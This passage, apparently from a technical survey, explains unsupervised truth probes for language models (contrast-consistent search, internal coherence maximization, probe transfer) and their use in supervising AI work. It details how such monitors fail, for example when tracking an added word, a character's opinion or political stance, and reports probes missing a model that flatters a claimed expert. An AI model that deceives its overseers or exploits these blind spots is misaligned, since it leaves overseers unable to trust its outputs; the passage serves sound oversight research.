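The consistency term, which expresses the method's central idea, was almost unnecessary, while the confidence term, meant only to prevent a useless solution, was essential. One possible explanation is that probes trained for consistency alone fell into that useless solution, assigning 0.5 to every statement. Schouten and Bloem prevented this by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the activations don't vary, but accuracy hardly improved.

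They explain that a probe can easily be consistent along directions where the activations vary very little. If the two members of a pair score 0.01 and −0.01 before the sigmoid function, the outputs are both almost exactly 0.5 and add up to 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions towards those with large variation. The sum of the two scores needs to be small relative to the scores themselves.

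This condition can replace the loss. For a direction v of length 1, let a = v·φ₊ and b = v·φ₋ be the scores of the two members of a pair. Scores of 3 and −3 have the product −9, scores of 0.1 and −0.1 have the product −0.01, and scores of 3 and 3 have the product 9. A good direction makes the sum of these products over all pairs as negative as possible. If X₊ is the table whose rows are the φ₊ of all the questions, and X₋ is the same for φ₋, the best v solves

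(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊)v = λv

with the most negative λ. Each solution v is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λ is twice the sum of the products ab. A computer can solve this directly, without the random starting points that make CCS unreliable. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point, while the eigenvector scored 82%. Where CCS gave stable results, the two methods had almost the same accuracy.

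The formula also shows how the principal-component method differs. That method maximises the sum of

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

The last term rewards opposite scores, just as the eigenvalue problem does, but a² and b² reward any large variation. This difference matters little when the activations are read at the answer word. When Schouten and Bloem read them one token later, at the full stop, the top principal component fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets, while the eigenvector scored 93% to 99%. So the finding that principal components do nearly as well as CCS depends on which token the activations come from.

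The eigenvalues can also show that a dataset mixes several features. If the pairs differ only in truth, one eigenvalue should stand out, as it does for the Amazon reviews. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two stood out, and CCS was near chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector. In one, a host served dinner to his guests, and the possible effects were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The first eigenvector had captured whether an option was good or bad news. The second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The eigenvalues didn't show which of the two features was truth, so the researchers needed the labels to find out.

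### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a structure that few other features of a language model are likely to share. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not distinguish truth from any other yes/no feature of the questions.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be 1 if the question mentions a planet, or 1 if it has an even number of letters. Take a probe that outputs h for the text ending in "Yes" and 1 − h for the text ending in "No". Then

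consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two is always 0

prediction = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

A probe can have the lowest possible loss while answering every question according to the number of letters. Each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 600 training questions is given by some probe with a loss of zero.

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. For example, a pair might have outputs 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the prediction from 0.85 to 0.15 but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is low only when an output is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an unmotivated bias and use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is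 0.01 in both cases. Flipping the answer to any question or set of questions therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A real CCS probe is linear, so it can't compute every rule, and training might still favour truth for reasons unrelated to the loss. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. On the training questions, though, the restriction to linear probes may not help much. With a single wording, 600 questions give 1,200 texts, and a probe on GPT-J has 4,096 weights, which is enough to fit practically any set of answers. The probe's answers to new questions then depend on which features are most prominent in the activations.

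### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to test which features the methods would detect. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the task of classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Without the distracting features, CCS, the top principal component and k-means clustering all did well, as in the original study.

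The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. All three methods' accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. The principal component and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS results depended on the random starting point, and many of the 50 probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

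A more natural distraction was the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everyone copies. Her opinion of each review was randomly set to positive or negative. All three methods mostly reproduced it and did poorly at classifying the reviews. Supervised probes worked well in all of the experiments, so the model still represented the sentiment, but the unsupervised methods did not find it.

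In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The task was to choose between two topics for a text. The prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would have, wrongly about companies and accurately about the other topics. The principal component and k-means methods mostly gave the right answers.

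The effects were weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. Alice's opinion had to be stated five times to produce a clear effect, and the anti-capitalist examples produced none. This matters because the models people use today have all had such training, while Chinchilla had not. The tests also use one dominant distraction that splits the questions exactly in half, which few real datasets would contain. They are good evidence that CCS has no built-in preference for truth, but weaker evidence about how often it fails on ordinary data.

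The probes may have represented Alice's opinion, or they may only have detected whether the last word of the text, "positive" or "negative", matched the word she used. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both explanations.

### Why the added word doesn't violate consistency

The word "banana" appears in both statements of a pair, so a probe that detects it would output 1 for both, giving a consistency loss of (1 + 1 − 1)² = 1, the worst possible value. So it seems that CCS should reject such a probe, and a reader raised this objection when the paper came out.

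One of the researchers replied that the probe doesn't detect the word alone. It detects a combination of the word and the answer, as in the first theorem. The table shows the outputs of both kinds of probe, with the symmetric loss:

| Prompt ends in | Probe | Output for "positive" | Output for "negative" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | detects "Banana" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shed | detects "Banana" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
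| Banana | detects the combination | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | detects the combination | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This works only if a linear probe can find the combination in the activations. As a simplified example of how it could, suppose the activations for "positive" and "negative" differ by d + e when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by d − e when it ends in "Shed", because the model carries the answer forward slightly differently after each word. Subtracting the group averages removes d, the average gap, and leaves +e for every "Banana" question and −e for every "Shed" question, which is enough for a probe to separate them.

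The review's true sentiment adds its own difference, +t for positive reviews and −t for negative ones. The top principal component follows whichever of e and t is larger, despite e coming from a meaningless word.

The researcher said that plots of the activations, which are not in the paper, supported this explanation. The reader remained sceptical that language models generally represent such combinations in a form that linear probes can use, and the researcher called the general claim speculation. The objection probably fails for this experiment, though, because this kind of linear probe uses only the difference φ₊ − φ₋. If some probes identified the added word 100% of the time, that difference must have depended on the word.

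Subtracting more averages might help, but it can also remove the truth. The researcher noted that truth is such a combination, since "positive" makes a true statement after a good review and a false one after a bad review. Schouten and Bloem describe a method by Laurito and colleagues that sorts the activations into clusters and then subtracts the averages within each cluster, which improved accuracy in various settings. In the simplified calculation, this removes d + e from the "Banana" questions and d − e from the "Shed" questions, leaving only t. But if the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, it would remove t instead.

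### Other people's beliefs

Future methods could use properties of truth besides the relation between a statement and its opposite, such as the rule that "A and B" is never more probable than A. Farquhar and colleagues expect such methods to rule out probes that detect random words, but not probes that detect what some person or group believes. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, religions or famous people helps a language model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. A probe that detected the beliefs of an imagined astrologer could therefore pass the consistency tests.

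Burns has argued that a model will represent only a few features that resemble truth, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Neither side has counted them, and the 20 orthogonal probes don't settle the question, because they may all represent the same feature.

Truth is also not always prominent enough for these methods to find. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla with an ordinary prompt and better when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and ignore common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction shouldn't matter to a method that detects what the model knows. But the instruction could also have changed what the model computed. Burns and colleagues say that CCS requires the model to actively evaluate whether its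 input is true, and the instruction might have made it do so.

### What the method needs from the answers

Each step of CCS makes a demand on the format of the answers:

- **Two answers that exclude each other.** They don't have to be "Yes" and "No", and Burns and colleagues also used "positive" and "negative".
- **Exactly one true answer.** If the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the two answers are Saturn and Mars, a probe that rightly outputs 0 for both has a loss of 1. Always outputting 0.4 costs only 0.2. The loss therefore trains the probe to accept one of two wrong answers.
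- **The same form in every pair.** The averages in step 3 only remove the wording of the answers if all the φ₊ share one ending and all the φ₋ share another. If one answer is "Jupiter, at just under ten hours" and the other is "Saturn", the difference between the activations also reflects their length, the number and the planets' names.
- **Texts that are otherwise identical.** COPA shows what can happen when the options also differ in another way, such as good and bad news.

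The position of the answer in the text also matters, at least for some models. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse on the last layer of GPT-J. A supervised probe on the same activations was unaffected, and CCS did better eight layers earlier. GPT-J predicts the next word, so its last layer may keep only what helps with that prediction.

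These demands apply only to the verdict, so the answer being judged can still be free text. For TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues put a written answer into the prompt, asked whether it was true or false, and built the contrast pair from the words "True" and "False". The same could be done with a whole page, but the page would need a definite verdict. Suppose a page about the length of Jupiter's day is mostly right but leaves out something important, and the probe outputs 0.6 for "True" and 0.4 for "False". These outputs are perfectly consistent, but the confidence loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and training can reduce it only by moving the probe towards a clear "True" or a clear "False".

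## Truth probes without balanced pairs or definite answers

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) works best when the set of questions is balanced, each question has exactly one true answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. Real outputs rarely meet all of these conditions, and researchers have tested how well truth probes and related methods work without them.

### When "Yes" is nearly always right

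Suppose a probe has to judge whether "Yes" or "No" is the right answer to "Is this plan safe?" for thousands of AI-written plans, nearly all of which are safe. CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. But here nearly all the "Yes" texts are true, so their average also contains whatever the model adds to true statements, and the subtraction removes that along with the word.

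A simplified calculation shows how the damage grows. Suppose true statements score +t along some direction in the activations, false statements score −t, and "Yes" is right for a share q of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average (2q − 1)t, and the "No" texts average −(2q − 1)t. Once each group's average is subtracted from its scores, the "Yes" score minus the "No" score is 4(1 − q)t if "Yes" is right and −4qt if "No" is right.

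| Share of questions with the answer "Yes" | Difference when "Yes" is right | Difference when "No" is right | Variance due to truth, compared with a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2t | −2t | 100% |
| 80% | 0.8t | −3.2t | 64% |
| 90% | 0.4t | −3.6t | 36% |
| 99% | 0.04t | −3.96t | 4% |

The probe answers "Yes" when the difference is above zero, so when 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", most questions lie just above the cutoff. If other influences scatter the differences with a standard deviation of t, the probe gets 66% of the "Yes" questions right, compared with 98% on a balanced set. It gets almost all the "No" questions right, so its overall accuracy is 69%, compared with 90% for a judge that always answered "Yes".

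The misplaced cutoff doesn't change the AUROC, because the subtraction shifts every question by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. However, unsupervised training favours directions with large variation, and truth varies less as the set becomes lopsided. Training may then settle on another direction, which lowers the AUROC too.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) created the imbalance deliberately by discarding questions with one of the two answers. Accuracy and AUROC both fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 on IMDb film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Milder imbalance did surprisingly little harm on some datasets. The researchers also point out that balancing a training set is circular, since it requires knowing the right answers.

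In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on Llama 3.1 models that had only been pre-trained. Besides CCS and the top principal component, they tried bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, then relabels them with its own earlier labels in the prompt. They also tried easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on true labels for a much easier task, in this case judging whether one number is larger than another.

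In one experiment, researchers trained probes on solutions to school maths problems, varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. They measured how well each probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse than those trained on a balanced set, as the calculation predicts. But CCS and principal-component probes trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as those trained on the balanced set.

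The calculation treats the two cases as mirror images, so it can't explain why they differ. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more than correct ones do. Some are absurd from the first line and others go wrong only at the end, so the model may represent some as much more false than others. Subtracting the average would leave that variation in place. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. In practice, supervisors of capable systems see mostly correct work, which is the harmful case.

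Another experiment used sequences of computer commands, some harmless and some part of an attack. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were harmless, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. On that smaller model, CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. The easy-to-hard probe wasn't trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance couldn't affect it.

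Even 0.87 is modest for finding rare attacks. If the scores for attacks and harmless sequences follow bell curves with equal spread, and 1% of sequences are attacks, then only about 4% of the sequences flagged at a cutoff midway between the two averages are attacks. The dataset may also make the task too easy. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the harmless sequences but no steps in the attacks, so a probe could partly separate the two by recognizing the weaker model's writing.

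Canavan and colleagues suggest labeling the training set with a crude classifier and then resampling it to make it more balanced, though they did not test this. They add that the crude labels might fail for the reasons that follow.

### Questions that have no right answer

CCS pushes the probe towards a clear verdict on every question. To see whether other methods better handle questions with no definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A model rewrote the claims so that nobody could objectively mark them right or wrong. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and the political claims scores in between.

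The researchers measured this with a quantity they call relative confidence. If G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and P the set for the political claims, it is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where Var is the variance and μ the average score. Suppose half of the maths scores are +1 and half are −1. If all the political claims score 0, relative confidence is 100%. If they also split between +1 and −1, it is 50%, because the method is as decisive about politics as about arithmetic. If they all score 2, it falls to 33%, since the method has sorted the items by subject.

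Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. If the political and maths scores had the same average, this means the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the maths scores. Bootstrapped prompting separated right from wrong solutions well but was overconfident about the political claims. CCS partly sorted the items by the dataset they came from.

A supervised probe did well when the researchers trained it to output 0.5 for the political claims, so the activations contained the needed information, but someone had to label which claims were value judgements. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic, and the obvious difference between the two probably led some methods to sort claims by subject. A research report would mix checkable and uncheckable claims much more closely, which might remove that shortcut but would also make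 the uncheckable claims harder to recognise.

### When something else stands out more than truth

Earlier experiments showed that CCS can follow a random word or a character's opinion instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues repeated these experiments with more methods and with distractions that were less artificial. Each prompt contained a maths problem, one right and one wrong solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In one version, the researchers also added that a professor had given one of the two answers, which they picked at random.

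The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. The researchers suspect that agreement with a person is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense. But a professor's answer is a reasonable clue in ordinary text, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this professor was right only half the time, so part of the drop may come from sensible trust in experts.

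A stronger case, with no added text, uses LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The statements are labeled for factual correctness and for political stance, and the two sets of labels don't correlate. With a prompt about whether a statement was politically left-wing, all the methods agreed more with the stance labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, all except ensembles of principal-component probes still did.

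With online comments, too, most methods tracked a different property from the one the prompt asked about. All except bootstrapped prompting tracked whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Prominence may not be the only reason for the LIAR result, because a reader can often tell a statement's stance from its wording but needs outside facts to check whether it is true. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers without reasoning may not know whether many of the statements are true.

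The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. One combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that at least some tracked the truth. The other added the easy labelled task to the CCS training. Cluster-Norm, Laurito and colleagues' method of subtracting averages within clusters, did not appreciably improve accuracy on the professor test.

Such failures are hard to notice in real use. A developer who has the answers can check a probe against them and find that it tracks political stance, but unsupervised methods are meant for questions where nobody has the answers.

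### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the probe with a search for labels. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

Suppose a model must label four claims: Jupiter's day is shorter than Earth's, Earth's is shorter than Jupiter's, Saturn's is shorter than Mars's, and Mars's is shorter than Saturn's. If the labels are true, false, true, false, anyone who knows the planets can predict the fourth from the other three. The labels true, false, false, true follow no obvious rule, so each is hard to predict from the others. Reversing all the correct labels gives another regular pattern, but a model that has learned what the word "true" normally means should assign it a lower probability. ICM can use this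 difference to decide which claims to label true, whereas CCS has no way to tell the correct labels from their reverse.

The method gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and P is the pre-trained model's probability for that label given the other examples. I(D) counts contradictions, and the constant α sets how much predictability matters compared with consistency. Without the second term, labelling everything "true" could score very well, because each label would be easy to predict.

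The search starts with about eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model considers most likely.
2. It resolves any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the one with the highest score.
3. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls, it accepts the change with probability exp(ΔU/T), where ΔU is the change in U and T decreases over time.

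In the main experiments, T started at 10 and fell to about 1.1 after 2,560 steps. The chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 therefore fell from 82% to about 17%. Accepting such changes lets the search escape from a bad start, and accuracy dropped only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

ICM's consistency rule for maths solutions and for TruthfulQA is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. Both may be false, so ICM, unlike CCS, doesn't need a right answer in every pair. It still needs each item to be either true or false.

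Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from different sources and measured their accuracy:

| Task | True or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% (true) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer correct? | 92.0% (true) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
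| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (true) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about 1 point of true labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the chatbot replies, where the ground truth was a majority vote of four people. On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. ICM also beat CCS by a large margin on these benchmarks.

The researchers then flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as ICM's, and used each set as examples in the model's prompt. ICM's labels worked better. This reverses the usual pattern in weak-to-strong training, where random errors do the least harm. ICM's errors are likely to be ones the model would make anyway, so they may do less harm in its prompt. A prompt also holds too few examples for random errors to average out.

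Wen and colleagues also applied the method to open-ended work. They used a version of ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained Claude 4 Sonnet on these labels to score replies, and used the scores to train an assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded the replies, so the result reflects that model's scores rather than an independent check.

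ICM did no better than guessing on a task built to defeat it. In each pair of poems, one mentioned the sun, and that one was always the "right" answer. The model was told only to pick the better poem. ICM can bring out a concept the model already uses for the task, but it can't find a private preference that the examples don't reveal.

This failure is harmless because the score at least shows that the method learned nothing about the sun. It would be worse if ICM found coherent labels for the wrong concept, as most methods did on the political statements. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. Bootstrapped prompting was overconfident about value claims, so ICM may be too, though they didn't test ICM directly.

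### From short statements to other tasks

If unsupervised methods can't be trusted to find truth, researchers can train a probe on labeled statements that are easy to check, then apply it to work that is hard to check. The four studies below tested this kind of transfer and reached quite different conclusions.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short factual statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and similar topics. The probes transferred to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the model's short answers to trivia questions, questions about a passage, and summaries. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The same probes detected almost nothing in a copy of the model with random weights, so they relied on something the model had learned.

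Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a weak standard. In a more practical test, the probe filtered the model's answers to trivia questions, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. This means it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, which made it much too lenient, like many model judges.

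In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had models write their own answers to questions from seven datasets. A language model judged each answer against a reference, and the researchers trained a separate probe on each dataset to predict these judgments. The probes transferred between three sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere, for example between those sets and biology or maths.

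Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. That is a loose threshold, because random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0. Even a similarity of 0.3 would be a sign of shared structure.

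They also trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. With an ordinary cutoff, these probes accepted on average 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. Calibrating the cutoff in a standard way changed this to 56% and 25%. With a stricter calibration, the probes accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the subject matter. They built sets of statements that were true by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, within a work of fiction, or ethically. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others and transferred to some existing tests of deception.

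These probes did little better than chance on two kinds of dishonesty, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model answered a science question and then switched its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. The low score in the second case partly reflects that labeling, since a probe that perfectly detected true statements would have an AUROC of 0. The first failure is more worrying for supervision because assistants that flatter their users are a common risk.

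When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and dishonesty together, it did well on every one. They conclude that the activations contain directions ranging from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one. To show this, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on each domain. The new probes still worked in their own domains, but their performance fell towards chance in the others.

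Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" transferred to negated statements and to two statements joined by "and". They largely failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The failures began with lists of three cities. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse with two operations, and worse still with three.

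A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. So the model represented some information about the right count, in a form the first probe couldn't detect. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length contributed.

| Study | What the probe judges | Main model | Transfer worked | Transfer failed |
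|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | given statements and answers, short model answers | Llama 3.1 8B | question answering, summaries | negation, in weaker models |
| Azizian and colleagues | the model's own short answers | Qwen 2.5 7B | between factual question sets | most other pairs of tasks |
| Ying and colleagues | given statements, the model's own replies | Llama 3.3 70B | five kinds of truth, some deception tests | flattery, reversed honesty |
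| Poulis and colleagues | given statements | Llama 3.1 8B | negation, "and" | counting, multi-step arithmetic |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure similarity. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison of two probes, w_A and w_B, by how much the activations vary in each direction:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary then count for little. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

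The formula also equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so a probe whose scores correlate with its scores must do well too, which makes the 98% less surprising. The measure also can't predict whether a probe will work on a new task, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled items from that task. It does show that two probes can look nearly perpendicular and still classify the data similarly.

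The studies also differ in how they trained probes on many tasks. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain in its test. Azizian and colleagues left the target task out, and the probe failed. When they included it, the joint probe performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. These results are compatible, because one direction can work for many known tasks and still fail on a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

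Probe results also depend on the layer. Azizian and colleagues mainly used the last layer, while Bao and colleagues and Ying and colleagues chose earlier ones. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, probes trained on simple city statements classified the negated versions almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers. Telling the model to assess whether the statement was correct also changed the directions and helped arithmetic probes transfer to simple facts. A probe's weak transfer may therefore depend as much on the layer and prompt researchers use as on what the model represents.

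Model size probably plays a part too. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in the oldest and smallest Llama model, but worked for all six in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Larger models might also count and calculate well enough for probes to work on Poulis and colleagues' harder statements. All of these models are far behind current ones, and the four studies can't show whether the trend continues.

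The papers' conclusions differ more than some of their numbers do. In Bao and colleagues' trivia test, the gap between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted was about 28 points. In Azizian and colleagues' tests on unseen tasks, it was 18 points with the ordinary cutoff and 31 with standard calibration. The tests aren't directly comparable, but either result could support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion.

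### Splitting a free answer into claims

All four studies use only single statements or short answers, and Bao and colleagues list long answers as untested. A paragraph is harder because it has no single opposite. Putting "It is false that" in front of it produces a statement that is true if even one sentence in the paragraph is wrong. If a paragraph makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, all ten will be true only about 60% of the time. A true-or-false verdict on the whole paragraph therefore gives little information about how good it is or where the mistake lies.

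An obvious approach is to split the answer into claims, rewrite each so that it makes sense by itself, and let the probe judge them one at a time. Suppose a model writes:

> Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet, just under ten hours. It would probably spin even faster if a magnetic brake had not slowed it when it was young, which makes it the most fascinating planet.

The result might be these four claims:

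| Claim | Can a true/false probe judge it? |
|---|---|
| Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet | yes |
| Jupiter's day lasts just under ten hours | yes, if "just under" is clear enough |
| A magnetic brake probably slowed the young Jupiter | doubtful, because it is a proposal and the claim is hedged |
| Jupiter is the most fascinating planet | no |

The rewriting already involves judgement. "It" has to become "Jupiter", and dropping "probably" from the third claim would make a reasonable statement overconfident. Somebody also has to remove the fourth claim, because a probe without an "undecided" option will score it anyway, as happened with the political claims.

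Splitting an answer into parts and judging each one assumes that the answer is true if all its parts are. In "Earth's day has grown longer because Jupiter spins fast", both halves are true, but the word "because" makes the sentence false. Checking only the halves misses the error. Proofs have the same problem, since each line may be true without following from the line before.

Scoring a whole answer also requires a rule for combining the verdicts on its claims. If the score is the share of true claims, an answer with nine trivial truths and one dangerous falsehood gets 90%. Rejecting an answer if any claim fails is safer but produces more false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will flag at least one claim in 64% of answers that contain twenty claims, all of them true.

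A list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer omits. An explanation of why Jupiter's day is shorter than Earth's may leave out the Moon, and every claim it contains could still pass. A rubric can catch this omission if its writer thought of the Moon.

Splitting also brings back the imbalance, because "Yes" is the right verdict on most claims in a competent answer. Training CCS on these claims would weaken the truth signal in the way described above. One could negate a random half of the claims before asking about them, which would make "Yes" right about half the time, whatever the share of true claims. This wouldn't require anyone to know which claims are true.

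But this adds a prominent feature that a probe can track instead of truth. If 95% of the original claims are true, a probe that answers "Yes" to every claim without an added "not" and "No" to every claim with one will be right 95% of the time. Its "No" to a negated claim counts as approval of the original, so the probe approves every original claim, including the false ones.
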